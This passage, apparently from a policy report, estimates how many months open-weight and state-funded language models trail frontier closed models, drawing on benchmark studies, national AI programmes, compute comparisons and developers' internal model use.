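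Other tests of long tasks mostly agree. According to a copy of the newsletter Import AI on 4o4-ai, a study of time horizons on hacking tasks found that Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind. The study used ten security professionals' estimates of how long each task takes. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as much steadier over long attacks than GLM-5.2, which solved none of the challenges in one of the security firm's suites. On the firm's hardest set, K3 had no verified solutions either.

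A reader commenting on the threshold study by Ihle and colleagues pointed to an earlier case. METR gave the November 2025 version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

The difference between answering questions and doing long work also appears within a single model. CAISI compared that same version, Kimi K2 Thinking, with Claude Opus 4, which was five and a half months older. K2 Thinking scored higher on graduate-level science questions (84% against 79%) and on both mathematics tests. It scored lower on the tests that require using tools over many steps, solving 56% of the software bugs in SWE-Bench Verified against 67% for Opus 4, and 50.5% of the tasks in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark, against 66.7%.

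Two results suggest a smaller gap. In June 2026 the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because it reports a private test of long, realistic office work. Each task gives the model a large collection of files and asks for something like a spreadsheet or a presentation, and K3 took nearly an hour per task on average. It came second, with a rating of 1543 to Claude Fable 5's 1574, and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, so K3 was only about seven weeks behind on this test. Open-weight models may trail less in office work than in hacking, or K3 may be unusually good at office work.

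| Tester | Date | Open-weight model | What the test measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Average since 2023 | General ability | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best available each day | General ability | 4 months, or 6 by a strict rule |
| Ihle and colleagues | 2026 | Many | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
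| Ihle and colleagues | 2026 | Many | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 6 months |

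### The lag grows between releases

Raschka gives two figures for the age of Kimi K3.1 Pro's level. When the model's weights came out on 4 November 2026, the figure was 64 days, counted from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December it was 93 days, though the model had not changed.

A verifier's lag therefore grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Kimi K3, for example, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July, and K3.1 Pro's weights followed about 100 days later. A verifier that ran K3 for that whole period would have started about three months behind and ended about six and a half months behind, with an average lag of 145 days, or nearly five months. As a rule of thumb, the average lag is the release-day lag plus half the time until the next release. Most published figures, including UK AISI's and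 Raschka's list above, are release-day figures, so they give the lag at its lowest. Epoch AI's four months is an average over all days, so it already includes the growth.

Announcement dates can also be misleading, because a verifier that needs its own copy of a model has to wait for the weights. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November, a delay of only 12 days.

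The gap in ability also grows between releases, as it did for Kimi K2.6, but in jumps. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese developers after K3, during which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released four strong models between them. In late October, Artificial Analysis expected K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap on its Intelligence Index, a separate scale, from 12 points to 3. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by 4 December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. Artificial Analysis sometimes revises the index, so the two gaps may not be strictly comparable. If they are, about six weeks of closed releases cancelled out all or nearly all of the gain.

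### Why the estimates disagree

Some biases make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. The best documented is training towards public tests. Questions from a public benchmark can leak into a model's training data, or a developer can keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test goes up. Closed developers can do this too, but both Ihle and colleagues and Epoch AI suspect that open-weight developers do it more, and Epoch AI gives this as one reason why its four months may be too short. (Another is that closed developers don't release all their best models, which a later section takes up.)

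In CAISI's two software tests, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on the private test than on the public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose tasks are public, V4 Pro solved 74% and GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on the public test and 42% on the private one. Task length may explain some of the difference, because rewriting a whole program is probably a longer job than fixing one bug, and open-weight models do worse on long jobs.

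Ihle and colleagues speculate that the gap between open-weight and closed models may be wider on real work than even private benchmarks show. Benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can score, and developers everywhere train on such tasks. The large companies that build closed models probably also have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers.

Self-reported results also tend to make the gap look smaller, since developers choose which scores to publish and under what settings. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below Opus 4.6, an older model than either, on PortBench. In the data that Ihle and colleagues used, all the open-weight crossings on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam come from self-reported scores.

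Such claims are not always inflated. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, warned that nobody outside the company could check Moonshot's figures until the weights were public. But Artificial Analysis had already published results from its own tests. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the model at 55 points, fourth on the Intelligence Index, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, notes that this put it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Maier also reports that Moonshot deliberately weakened the model's ability to write working attacks. Its lag in hacking may therefore be longer than these general scores suggest, which matters to a verifier that wants to use it for hacking.

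Hosting is one of several other biases that make the gap look longer than it is. Testers who want to keep private questions away from a Chinese developer's servers often use a copy of the model hosted by another company, and small errors in that company's set-up can lower the scores without anyone noticing. Ihle and colleagues point out that this affects private benchmarks most, so it may account for part of the difference between their two figures. CAISI avoided the problem by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' own scores.

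Weak elicitation has the same effect. UK AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and says its results probably understate their capabilities slightly. In CAISI's tests, using Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5–10%. That was a bigger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on the same tests, which was less than two percentage points.

The lucky early scores described in the previous section also lengthen the measured gap, while Epoch AI's lenient matching rule shortens it. In October 2025, Epoch AI noted that the newest open-weight models had too few scores to be included in its index, so the gap at that time probably looked longer than it was.

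Finally, some "private" tests are exposed to the developers of closed models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-2 sends its hidden puzzles to closed developers' servers whenever it tests their models, and warns that the puzzles could leak. Ihle and colleagues note that both kinds of exposure can only help closed models, which would make the gap look longer. Exposure may therefore account for some of their eight-to-ten-month gap.

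### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

Published estimates of the lag differ most for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek's technical report puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time, while CAISI estimates that it trails the frontier by eight months.

An evaluator can change such a figure a lot by choosing which tests to use, and there are reasons for suspicion here. CAISI is a US government agency judging a Chinese model, and it built some of the tests itself, including PortBench, whose tasks outsiders cannot inspect. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance and not by their results. It also reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, so a faulty copy of the model probably did not cause the low scores elsewhere.

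That answers the charge of picking tests to suit a conclusion, but the weighting is still open to question. Abstract reasoning counts for a fifth of CAISI's overall score, and V4 Pro's only result in that category is from ARC-AGI-2, where it scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%. ARC-AGI-2 is one of the tests with an exposure problem. V4 Pro's hacking score also comes from a single benchmark, and CAISI ran only part of it and estimated the rest statistically.

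The reader who pointed Ihle and colleagues to METR's figure for Kimi K2 also noted that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores differ from the official ones. CAISI, which averages results over tasks in its own way, gave Opus 4.6 63%, for example, while the official score is about 69%. Ihle and colleagues replied that they would rather not mix the two sets of scores, because the settings differ. CAISI's scoring doesn't obviously favour the American models in its comparison, since their scores came out lower too.

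UK AISI's results are an outside check, though only for hacking. They put V4 Pro five months behind on narrow tasks and more than seven on long attacks. DeepSeek's estimate of two months is well below both, and CAISI's estimate of eight is near the figure for long attacks. Eight months is probably somewhat too long for V4 Pro's general ability, but it is much closer than DeepSeek's two.

### A working range

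A verifier that always runs the best open-weight model should expect it to trail the frontier in general ability by four to eight months, usually. Four months is Epoch AI's average, which rests on a lenient rule and mostly public tests. Eight months is CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro and the low end of Ihle and colleagues' range on private benchmarks. The lag can briefly fall to two months after a strong release, as it did with K3.1 Pro.

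For long, multi-step work, a lag of six to ten months is more realistic. GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind on hacking time horizons, and GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on UK AISI's simulated networks. A lag of nearly seven months at release would grow to about ten if a verifier had to wait 100 days for a better model, as users of K3 did. This range is less certain than the one for general ability because most of the evidence comes from hacking, and K3's result on office work suggests that the lag could be much shorter in some fields.

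Time horizons double every four months, so an open-weight model that lags by six to ten months has a time horizon roughly a third to a sixth as long as the best closed model's.

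## How far state-funded models trail company models

A verifier that downloads its models depends on companies continuing to release them. Governments could train a model instead, and several already do. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as government-built even if a university or private company does the work, as long as the state can steer it. By that definition, the best state-funded model of 2026 was about eight months behind the closed frontier when it came out. The main European state-funded models were two to three and a half years behind.

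### The main public efforts

Switzerland's Apertus is the most fully documented state-funded model. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They trained the same models further to make Apertus 1.5, which they released in July 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, compare it with other developers' models on the same tests.

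The larger 2025 Apertus model scored 70.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 46.6% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. OpenAI reported similar scores, 70.0% and 48.1%, for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of November 2022, so the lag was 33 months. Apertus 1.5 scored 76.5% on MMLU and 70.3% on HumanEval. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and 67.0% in March 2023, so 40 months later Apertus 1.5 had caught up in simple programming but not in general knowledge.

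Apertus 1.5 does better in its optional reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. In that mode it solved 28% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to pass that level, in September 2024, so Apertus 1.5 trails closed models by about 22 months in competition mathematics.

These matches are approximate because developers test their models with different prompts. But Xu and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size from December 2024, under their own conditions. It beat Apertus 1.5 on 17 of the 19 tests in their main comparison, including one about Switzerland.

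*EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model with 22.6 billion parameters that European universities and companies built to cover all 24 official EU languages and 11 others. In the Swiss team's tests, the model scored 69.0% on MMLU and 51.6% on HumanEval, about the level GPT-3.5 had reached more than three years earlier. Two other European projects have similar aims, so their lag will probably not be much shorter. OpenEuroLLM, a larger consortium, started in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million. The Dutch government put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, whose developers accept only data they have a legal right to use.

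The US non-profit Ai2 builds the OLMo models, partly with public money. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation promised it $75 million, and Nvidia added $77 million. Ai2's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, OLMo 3.1 Think, came out in December 2025. It solved 80% of the AIME math problems, more than the 74% OpenAI had reported for o1, released a year earlier. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, OLMo scored only about 40%, roughly what GPT-4 scored in 2023.

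The United Arab Emirates funds the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. In early 2026 MBZUAI released K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model that solved 85% of the AIME competition mathematics problems and scored 60% on the GPQA science questions. Anthropic had reported 59% on GPQA for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so K2 was about 19 months behind in science. It was about 14 months behind in mathematics.

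The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, is meant to use the national laboratories' data and computers to build AI models and agents for scientific research. Those models would not do most of a verifier's work, but the same computers could train a model that would.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea is the clearest case of a government aiming near the frontier. Its national AI model project began in June 2025 with the goal of reaching at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government chose five teams, gave them chips and data, and planned to eliminate some of them about every six months.

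Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, put the total budget of the Korean government's AI program at about $350 million, which they call a rounding error compared with what American companies spend. In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three of the teams. It also spent about $45 million on data, mostly Korean books, news articles and broadcasts.

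Four teams submitted models in the summer of 2026. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives their scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index:

- Motif Technologies, a start-up, scored 47 with Motif 3.
- Upstage, another start-up, scored 37.
- SK Telecom scored 35.
- LG AI Research scored 31.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, eight months before Motif 3, scored 48 on an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis has changed some of the tests since then, but a second comparison suggests a similar lag. In August, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 53 on the index, as Willison noted. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 level with a closed model from December 2025, so Motif 3, which scored six points lower, probably matches a somewhat older model.

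The other three Korean teams were much further behind. Their models all scored below 42 on the earlier version of the index, while the open-weight GLM-4.7 scored 42. Epoch AI gives GLM-4.7 144.6 on the ECI, a level that closed models had reached by April 2025, so the three Korean models were probably more than 15 months behind at release.

| Model | Main public backer | Release | Closed models at a similar level | Lag at release |
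|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | September 2025 | GPT-3.5 | 33 months |
| OLMo 3.1 Think 32B | United States, in part | December 2025 | o1 in mathematics, GPT-4 in science | 12 to 33 months |
| K2 Think V2 | United Arab Emirates | Early 2026 | o1 in mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in science | 14 to 19 months |
| EuroLLM-22B | European Union | February 2026 | GPT-3.5 | Over 36 months |
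| Apertus 1.5 70B | Switzerland | July 2026 | o1-preview in mathematics, GPT-4 elsewhere | 22 to 40 months |
| Motif 3 | South Korea | July 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | About 8 months |
| Other three Korean models | South Korea | July 2026 | Models from before April 2025 | Over 15 months |

The Korean figures come from a general index and the others from older tests of separate skills, so differences of a few months between rows mean little.

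### Chips and training computation

Public supercomputers are smaller than company clusters, and they serve many kinds of science. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes Alps, the machine on which the Swiss team trained Apertus. Its main section has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, and the training runs used up to 4,096 of them. Alps also runs weather forecasts, climate models and other simulations.

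Europe's largest public machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the same kind. Epoch AI counted 200,000 AI chips in Colossus, the cluster of Elon Musk's xAI, in March 2025. It also estimated that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The largest public machines are growing too. In October 2025 Nvidia and the Department of Energy announced one with 100,000 chips for Argonne National Laboratory.

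Training computation shows how much of this hardware each model used. It is usually measured as the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run, which is several trillion trillion (several times 10^24) for a large model. A good approximation for an ordinary model is six operations per parameter per token of training text. *Apertus* (2025), the first technical report on the Swiss model, gives 6.7 trillion trillion for the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 6.3 trillion trillion by this rule. The table uses this rule for Falcon and EuroLLM and Epoch AI's figures for company models. Epoch AI marks its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative.

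| Model | Developer | Release | Training computation (trillion trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 |
| Falcon 180B | Technology Innovation Institute (state-funded) | September 2023 | 3.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | September 2025 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 |
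| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 |
| EuroLLM-22B | European consortium | February 2026 | 0.5 |

OpenAI used about ten times as much computation for GPT-5 as the Swiss team used for Apertus, and xAI used about 75 times as much for Grok 4. But DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which were among the strongest open-weight models of their time, took less computation than Apertus.

At the efficiency of the Apertus run, all of Alps would take about 11 months to perform as many operations as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and all of JUPITER would take about five. A government could therefore match the computation used for a 2025 closed model such as GPT-5 if it stopped all other work on its largest machine for several months. Matching Grok 4 would take JUPITER about three years.

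### What causes the gap

Comparing Apertus with DeepSeek-V3.2 gives a rough way to separate the effect of chips from other causes. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.5 on the ECI, a level closed models had reached by April 2025, so it was about eight months behind when it came out. Apertus used more computation and came out 33 months behind. A shortage of chips might explain DeepSeek's lag, but it can't explain the additional two years for Apertus. The comparison is a little unfair to the Swiss team because it counts only the final training run, and companies also use a lot of computation on experiments beforehand.

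Part of the remaining gap comes from design. Apertus uses all of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek's, Alibaba's and Moonshot's models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of theirs. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. This design lets a developer build a much larger model with the same amount of computation.

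Staff and training methods also matter. Coles and colleagues describe a supercomputing centre training an AI model for the first time. Reading the training data overloaded the shared storage, so training speed varied. When the team checked websites' rules on data collection, internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. Blocking it would have cut off other scientists who used the centre.

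Problems continued after the main training run. Xu and colleagues left one late training stage out of the larger Apertus 1.5 because it seemed to make the model worse at mathematics. After the release, they found that a mismatched software setting was the cause. The core team has 23 people, though about 90 others contributed.

The biggest difference is probably in reasoning. Since o1, companies have improved their models mainly by training them to work through problems at length and rewarding correct answers, which requires large collections of tasks with checkable answers. Ai2 and MBZUAI trained their models this way, and both models solved at least 80% of the AIME problems, against 28% for Apertus 1.5. Ai2's OLMo did so with less than half as many parameters as Apertus. The EuroLLM developers instead removed all worked reasoning from the examples used to teach their model to follow instructions.

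The projects' aims also account for some of the gap. The Swiss team trained Apertus on text in more than 1,000 languages, used only openly available data, and excluded text from websites that had opted out of data collection, even if others had gathered it before the opt-out. These choices brought some benefit, as the smaller Apertus 1.5 trailed a Qwen model of similar size by 13 points on English knowledge tests but by only two or three on multilingual and cultural ones. Singapore's SEA-LION models, which Lu and colleagues discuss, have a similar aim for the languages of Southeast Asia.

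A verifier would not need most of this, because its model would only have to read code, logs and technical documents in a handful of languages. A state could also give the verifier legal permission to train on text that a public release could not include. It might still prefer to keep to published data so that other parties to the agreement could check what went into the model.

OLMo's results suggest that publishing everything does not hold a model back much. Ai2, which develops OLMo, also releases its data and methods, but it concentrates on English. Its 32-billion-parameter model beat the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 on most of the knowledge, mathematics and programming tests. Much of the remaining gap is therefore due to skill and language coverage, and the available scores can't cleanly separate the two.

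### Whether states could do better if they tried

CSCS (2026) quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, as saying that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". If so, its lag reflects what the Swiss chose to build and is weak evidence of what a government could achieve with a different goal, which a verifier's sponsors might have.

South Korea did, and the results give some support to the objection. Kan and colleagues report that Motif had fewer than 30 employees, had raised $17 million and trained Motif 3 on 768 Nvidia B200 chips, the same number the government supplied in the first half of the year. They put the cost of all its computing, including experiments, at about $15 million. Motif 3 was the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China. On this evidence, cost does not prevent a government from getting within eight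 months of the frontier.

But only one team in four managed it. LG and SK Telecom are far larger companies than Motif, yet their models scored at least 12 points lower. SK Telecom's model has 688 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Motif's. A leader of LG's AI research defended the company's modest progress by saying that it had to build much larger models before it could compete with the frontier (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). A verifier choosing a team in advance would have had no obvious reason to pick Motif, whose first model, published in June 2025, had only 2.6 billion parameters.

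The government eliminated Motif too, in August, because expert reviewers and test users gave it lower marks than its rivals. Benchmarks made up only 40 of the 100 points, and the ministry said that it cared about practical use as well as performance. The low marks may mean that Motif 3 is weaker in practice than its index score suggests. They may also reflect the reviewers' other concerns, such as the companies' plans for the Korean market, and Kan and colleagues point out that the user tests were not blind. When critics suggested that the teams had trained towards the tests, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. 안 (2026) reports in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침* that the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

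Even a government that sets out to reach the frontier is likely to add other aims, such as supporting national industry or spreading money among several companies. A verifier is a single user with a narrow job, so its sponsors could more easily avoid adding such aims. An international verifier would still face some pressure to add them, since each member state might want its own companies and chips involved.

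An older example is the United Arab Emirates' Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. It was released in September 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT, and performed at least as well as GPT-3.5 on most tests. Motif 3 had a similar lag of eight months. Judging by these two projects, an ambitious state that picks the right team can expect its model to be eight or nine months behind at release.

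### Whether the gap is widening

How far a state-funded model trails company models depends on whether the project's resources grow with the frontier. Apertus 1.5 came out almost 11 months after the first version, but its general knowledge advanced by only about four months on the closed models' timeline, from GPT-3.5's level towards GPT-4's. Its lag therefore grew by at least seven months. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) promises a second generation of Apertus in "months, not years". A new base model that used current methods could close much of that added lag.

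The gap in computation has widened far more. In 2023 OpenAI had used about five and a half times as much computation for GPT-4 as Abu Dhabi's institute used for Falcon 180B. Two years later the largest company run, for Grok 4, used about 75 times as much as the Swiss one. Computation alone doesn't determine performance, since GPT-5 scores higher on the ECI than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the computation, but no public project has come close to either model.

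In Korea the gap seems to have narrowed for a while. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) quotes a vice minister who said that the gap between the national teams and the world's best models had shrunk since the first round. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that by October the government accepted that the 95% target had become harder to reach, especially after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how quickly the frontier was moving. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, now says the aim is to bring the national models closer to the open-weight models used around the world.

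The ministry is responding by spending more. It is giving each remaining team about 1,000 B200 chips for the second half of 2026, which cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team to rent. A separate programme to build frontier models will start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the budget of the original contest. One reason for the larger sum, according to Kim (2026) in *AAII*, is that Korea's models have between about 300 and 750 billion parameters, while the largest companies' models have several trillion.

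The frontier advances while any such programme is under way. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". If designers aim to match the frontier as it stands when they start, a model that takes a year to plan, fund and train will be about a year behind when it comes out.

### Training a model or downloading one

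A verifier that wanted a new state-funded model, built mainly for frontier performance, could reasonably expect it to trail the best closed models by 8 to 18 months at release. The lower end is based on Motif 3 and Falcon 180B. The upper end is based on K2 Think V2 and the Korean teams other than Motif, which trailed by roughly 14 to 19 months where the lag can be measured. The upper half of the range is more likely, because three of the four Korean teams landed there or beyond it. A verifier that used one of today's European models would have to plan for a lag of two years or more.

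These figures measure the lag on release day, and a state-funded model's lag grows until the next release, as an open-weight model's does. By early December 2026, more than a year had passed since company models first reached the level that Motif 3 reached in July. If a programme released a new model every six months, as the Korean contest roughly does, its average lag would be about three months longer than its lag at release, or 11 to 21 months.

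A verifier that downloads the best open-weight model can expect a lag of four to eight months in general ability. Training its own model would add about 7 to 13 months. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that model could handle tasks only a third to a tenth as long as the downloaded one could. Downloading is also much cheaper.

Lu and colleagues describe a middle course, in which a government takes a strong open-weight model and trains it further on its own data. The verifier would keep nearly all of the model's ability, and could train it on the code and records that need checking and hold the adapted weights itself. It would not know exactly how the original developer had trained the model, and other parties might object to this if they distrusted the developer's home state.

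The main reason to train a model from scratch is to insure against losing access to new open-weight models. Kan and colleagues warn that open-weight licences are becoming more restrictive and that companies that now release their weights may stop. If all such releases ended, a state programme that kept a steady lag behind company models would surpass the last model the verifier had downloaded after roughly 7 to 13 months.

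That assumes the programme could keep its lag steady without new open-weight models, which is doubtful. The EuroLLM developers used models from Alibaba, Google and others to write and grade part of their training data, and the Swiss team used an Alibaba model as a judge in the last stage of training its smaller Apertus 1.5 model. South Korea has stricter rules on independence and disqualified Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, for using parts of an Alibaba model to process images and sound. But those rules cover a model's components, so a team can follow them and still learn a great deal from what other companies publish.

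## What separates the published gap from the lag a verifier would have

The gaps in the last two sections are between released models. A verifier would have to judge whatever a developer holds, including models that only the developer's own staff use. The verifier's own model would also have aged while it was being tested and prepared for work. Both effects make the real lag longer than the published one. Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, but notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

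### Adding up the total lag

The total lag is the time since any developer first held a model as good as the one the verifier runs. It has three parts:

total lag = gap at release + time since release + internal lead

The gap at release is the time between the first public closed model of a given level and the open-weight model that matches it. The time since release runs from the day the weights came out until today, and includes any security vetting and adaptation. The internal lead is how long the closed model's developer had been using a model of that level before the public could.

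Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, shows how much a developer's internal use of a model before release can add to the published gap. On 3 December, Ergo was 177 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which reached the public on 9 June, according to mythos.one's *Claude Mythos Release Date and What We Know So Far*. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that staff had been using an early version of a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, since 24 February, 105 days before Fable 5's release. Ergo's total lag was therefore 282 days before any verifier had begun to vet it.

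The two Anthropic models are probably close in ability. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an internal model broadly similar to both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The February version may have been somewhat weaker than the final one, so 105 days could be a little too long.

The internal lead in this sum is the lead at the level the verifier's model has reached. If a developer is now hiding a much stronger model, the lag in months stays the same, but the difference in ability is larger, because the developer has made more progress during those months than its public releases suggest.

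### How long developers keep models to themselves

Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use. Six weeks later, on 7 April, it announced the model and gave selected partners access to defend software against attack. It withheld general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The public got access to Fable 5 nine weeks after the announcement.

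*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) describes internal use lasting weeks or months as normal practice. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Acharya and Delaney) reported that the public would not get that model for months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to customers in a programme called Daybreak on 3 September 2026, with broad availability to follow (Constellation Research, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI also required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, so the model existed for some time before its internal use began.

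Companies may never release some of their models. Anthropic had a "Model 2" that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company did not intend to release it. The lead of such a model over public ones ends only when some company releases an equally strong model. Anthropic's risk report covers the models it held on 15 July, so if Model 2 was about as strong as Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, the lead was at least 48 days.

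The best evidence for a short lead comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March. None of these was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models of 19 May, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). Public documentation had therefore caught up within about three months. But documented models are not always released, and the public still could not use Mythos Preview on 19 May even though its system card had been published.

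This evidence also depends on the companies' cooperation. They confirmed to METR that the models they shared were their best. They could redact information or leave the exercise without anyone being told, and METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with them affected some of its judgements. A verifier with legal powers could ask for more.

The gap in ability between internal and public models may be growing. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed depends partly on the company's unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's earlier published estimate was about 1.7 times, and adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9. The results from public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),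 METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an article with the same title as Acharya and Delaney's report, gives a reason to expect longer leads. A company whose AI speeds up its own research has a strong incentive to keep that AI from competitors. But a company earns nothing from selling a model it withholds from customers, and a rival may release an equal one at any time. These pressures have so far kept most known leads to a few months.

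Even after a model is released, the developer's own version can be stronger than the public one. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and hacking, and lifts the relevant blocks in Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. It also trains "helpful only" versions without safeguards. Testers who measure the gap against Fable 5 in those fields could therefore underestimate the gap to the version Anthropic holds. Companies can also run their models on far more computing than customers can afford. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, puts the difference at something like 10,000 times.

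New laws may help a verifier measure the internal lead. Maheshwari and colleagues write that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI require developers to report on the risks of internal use. They recommend a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If each report gave the date internal use began, a verifier could calculate the lead by comparing that date with the model's release date.

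### Waiting and vetting

The age of a verifier's model depends on how often better open-weight models appear and how long the verifier takes to adopt one. If a better model appears every 100 days, as with Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, a verifier that adopts each one immediately runs a model released 50 days ago on average. Each day of preparation adds a day to the average lag, so a verifier that needs 60 days to prepare each model always runs one released 60 to 160 days ago, or 110 on average.

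Epoch AI's four-month figure already includes the waiting time, so a verifier that starts from it should add only preparation time and the internal lead. A verifier that starts from a release-day figure, such as Raschka's, should add all three.

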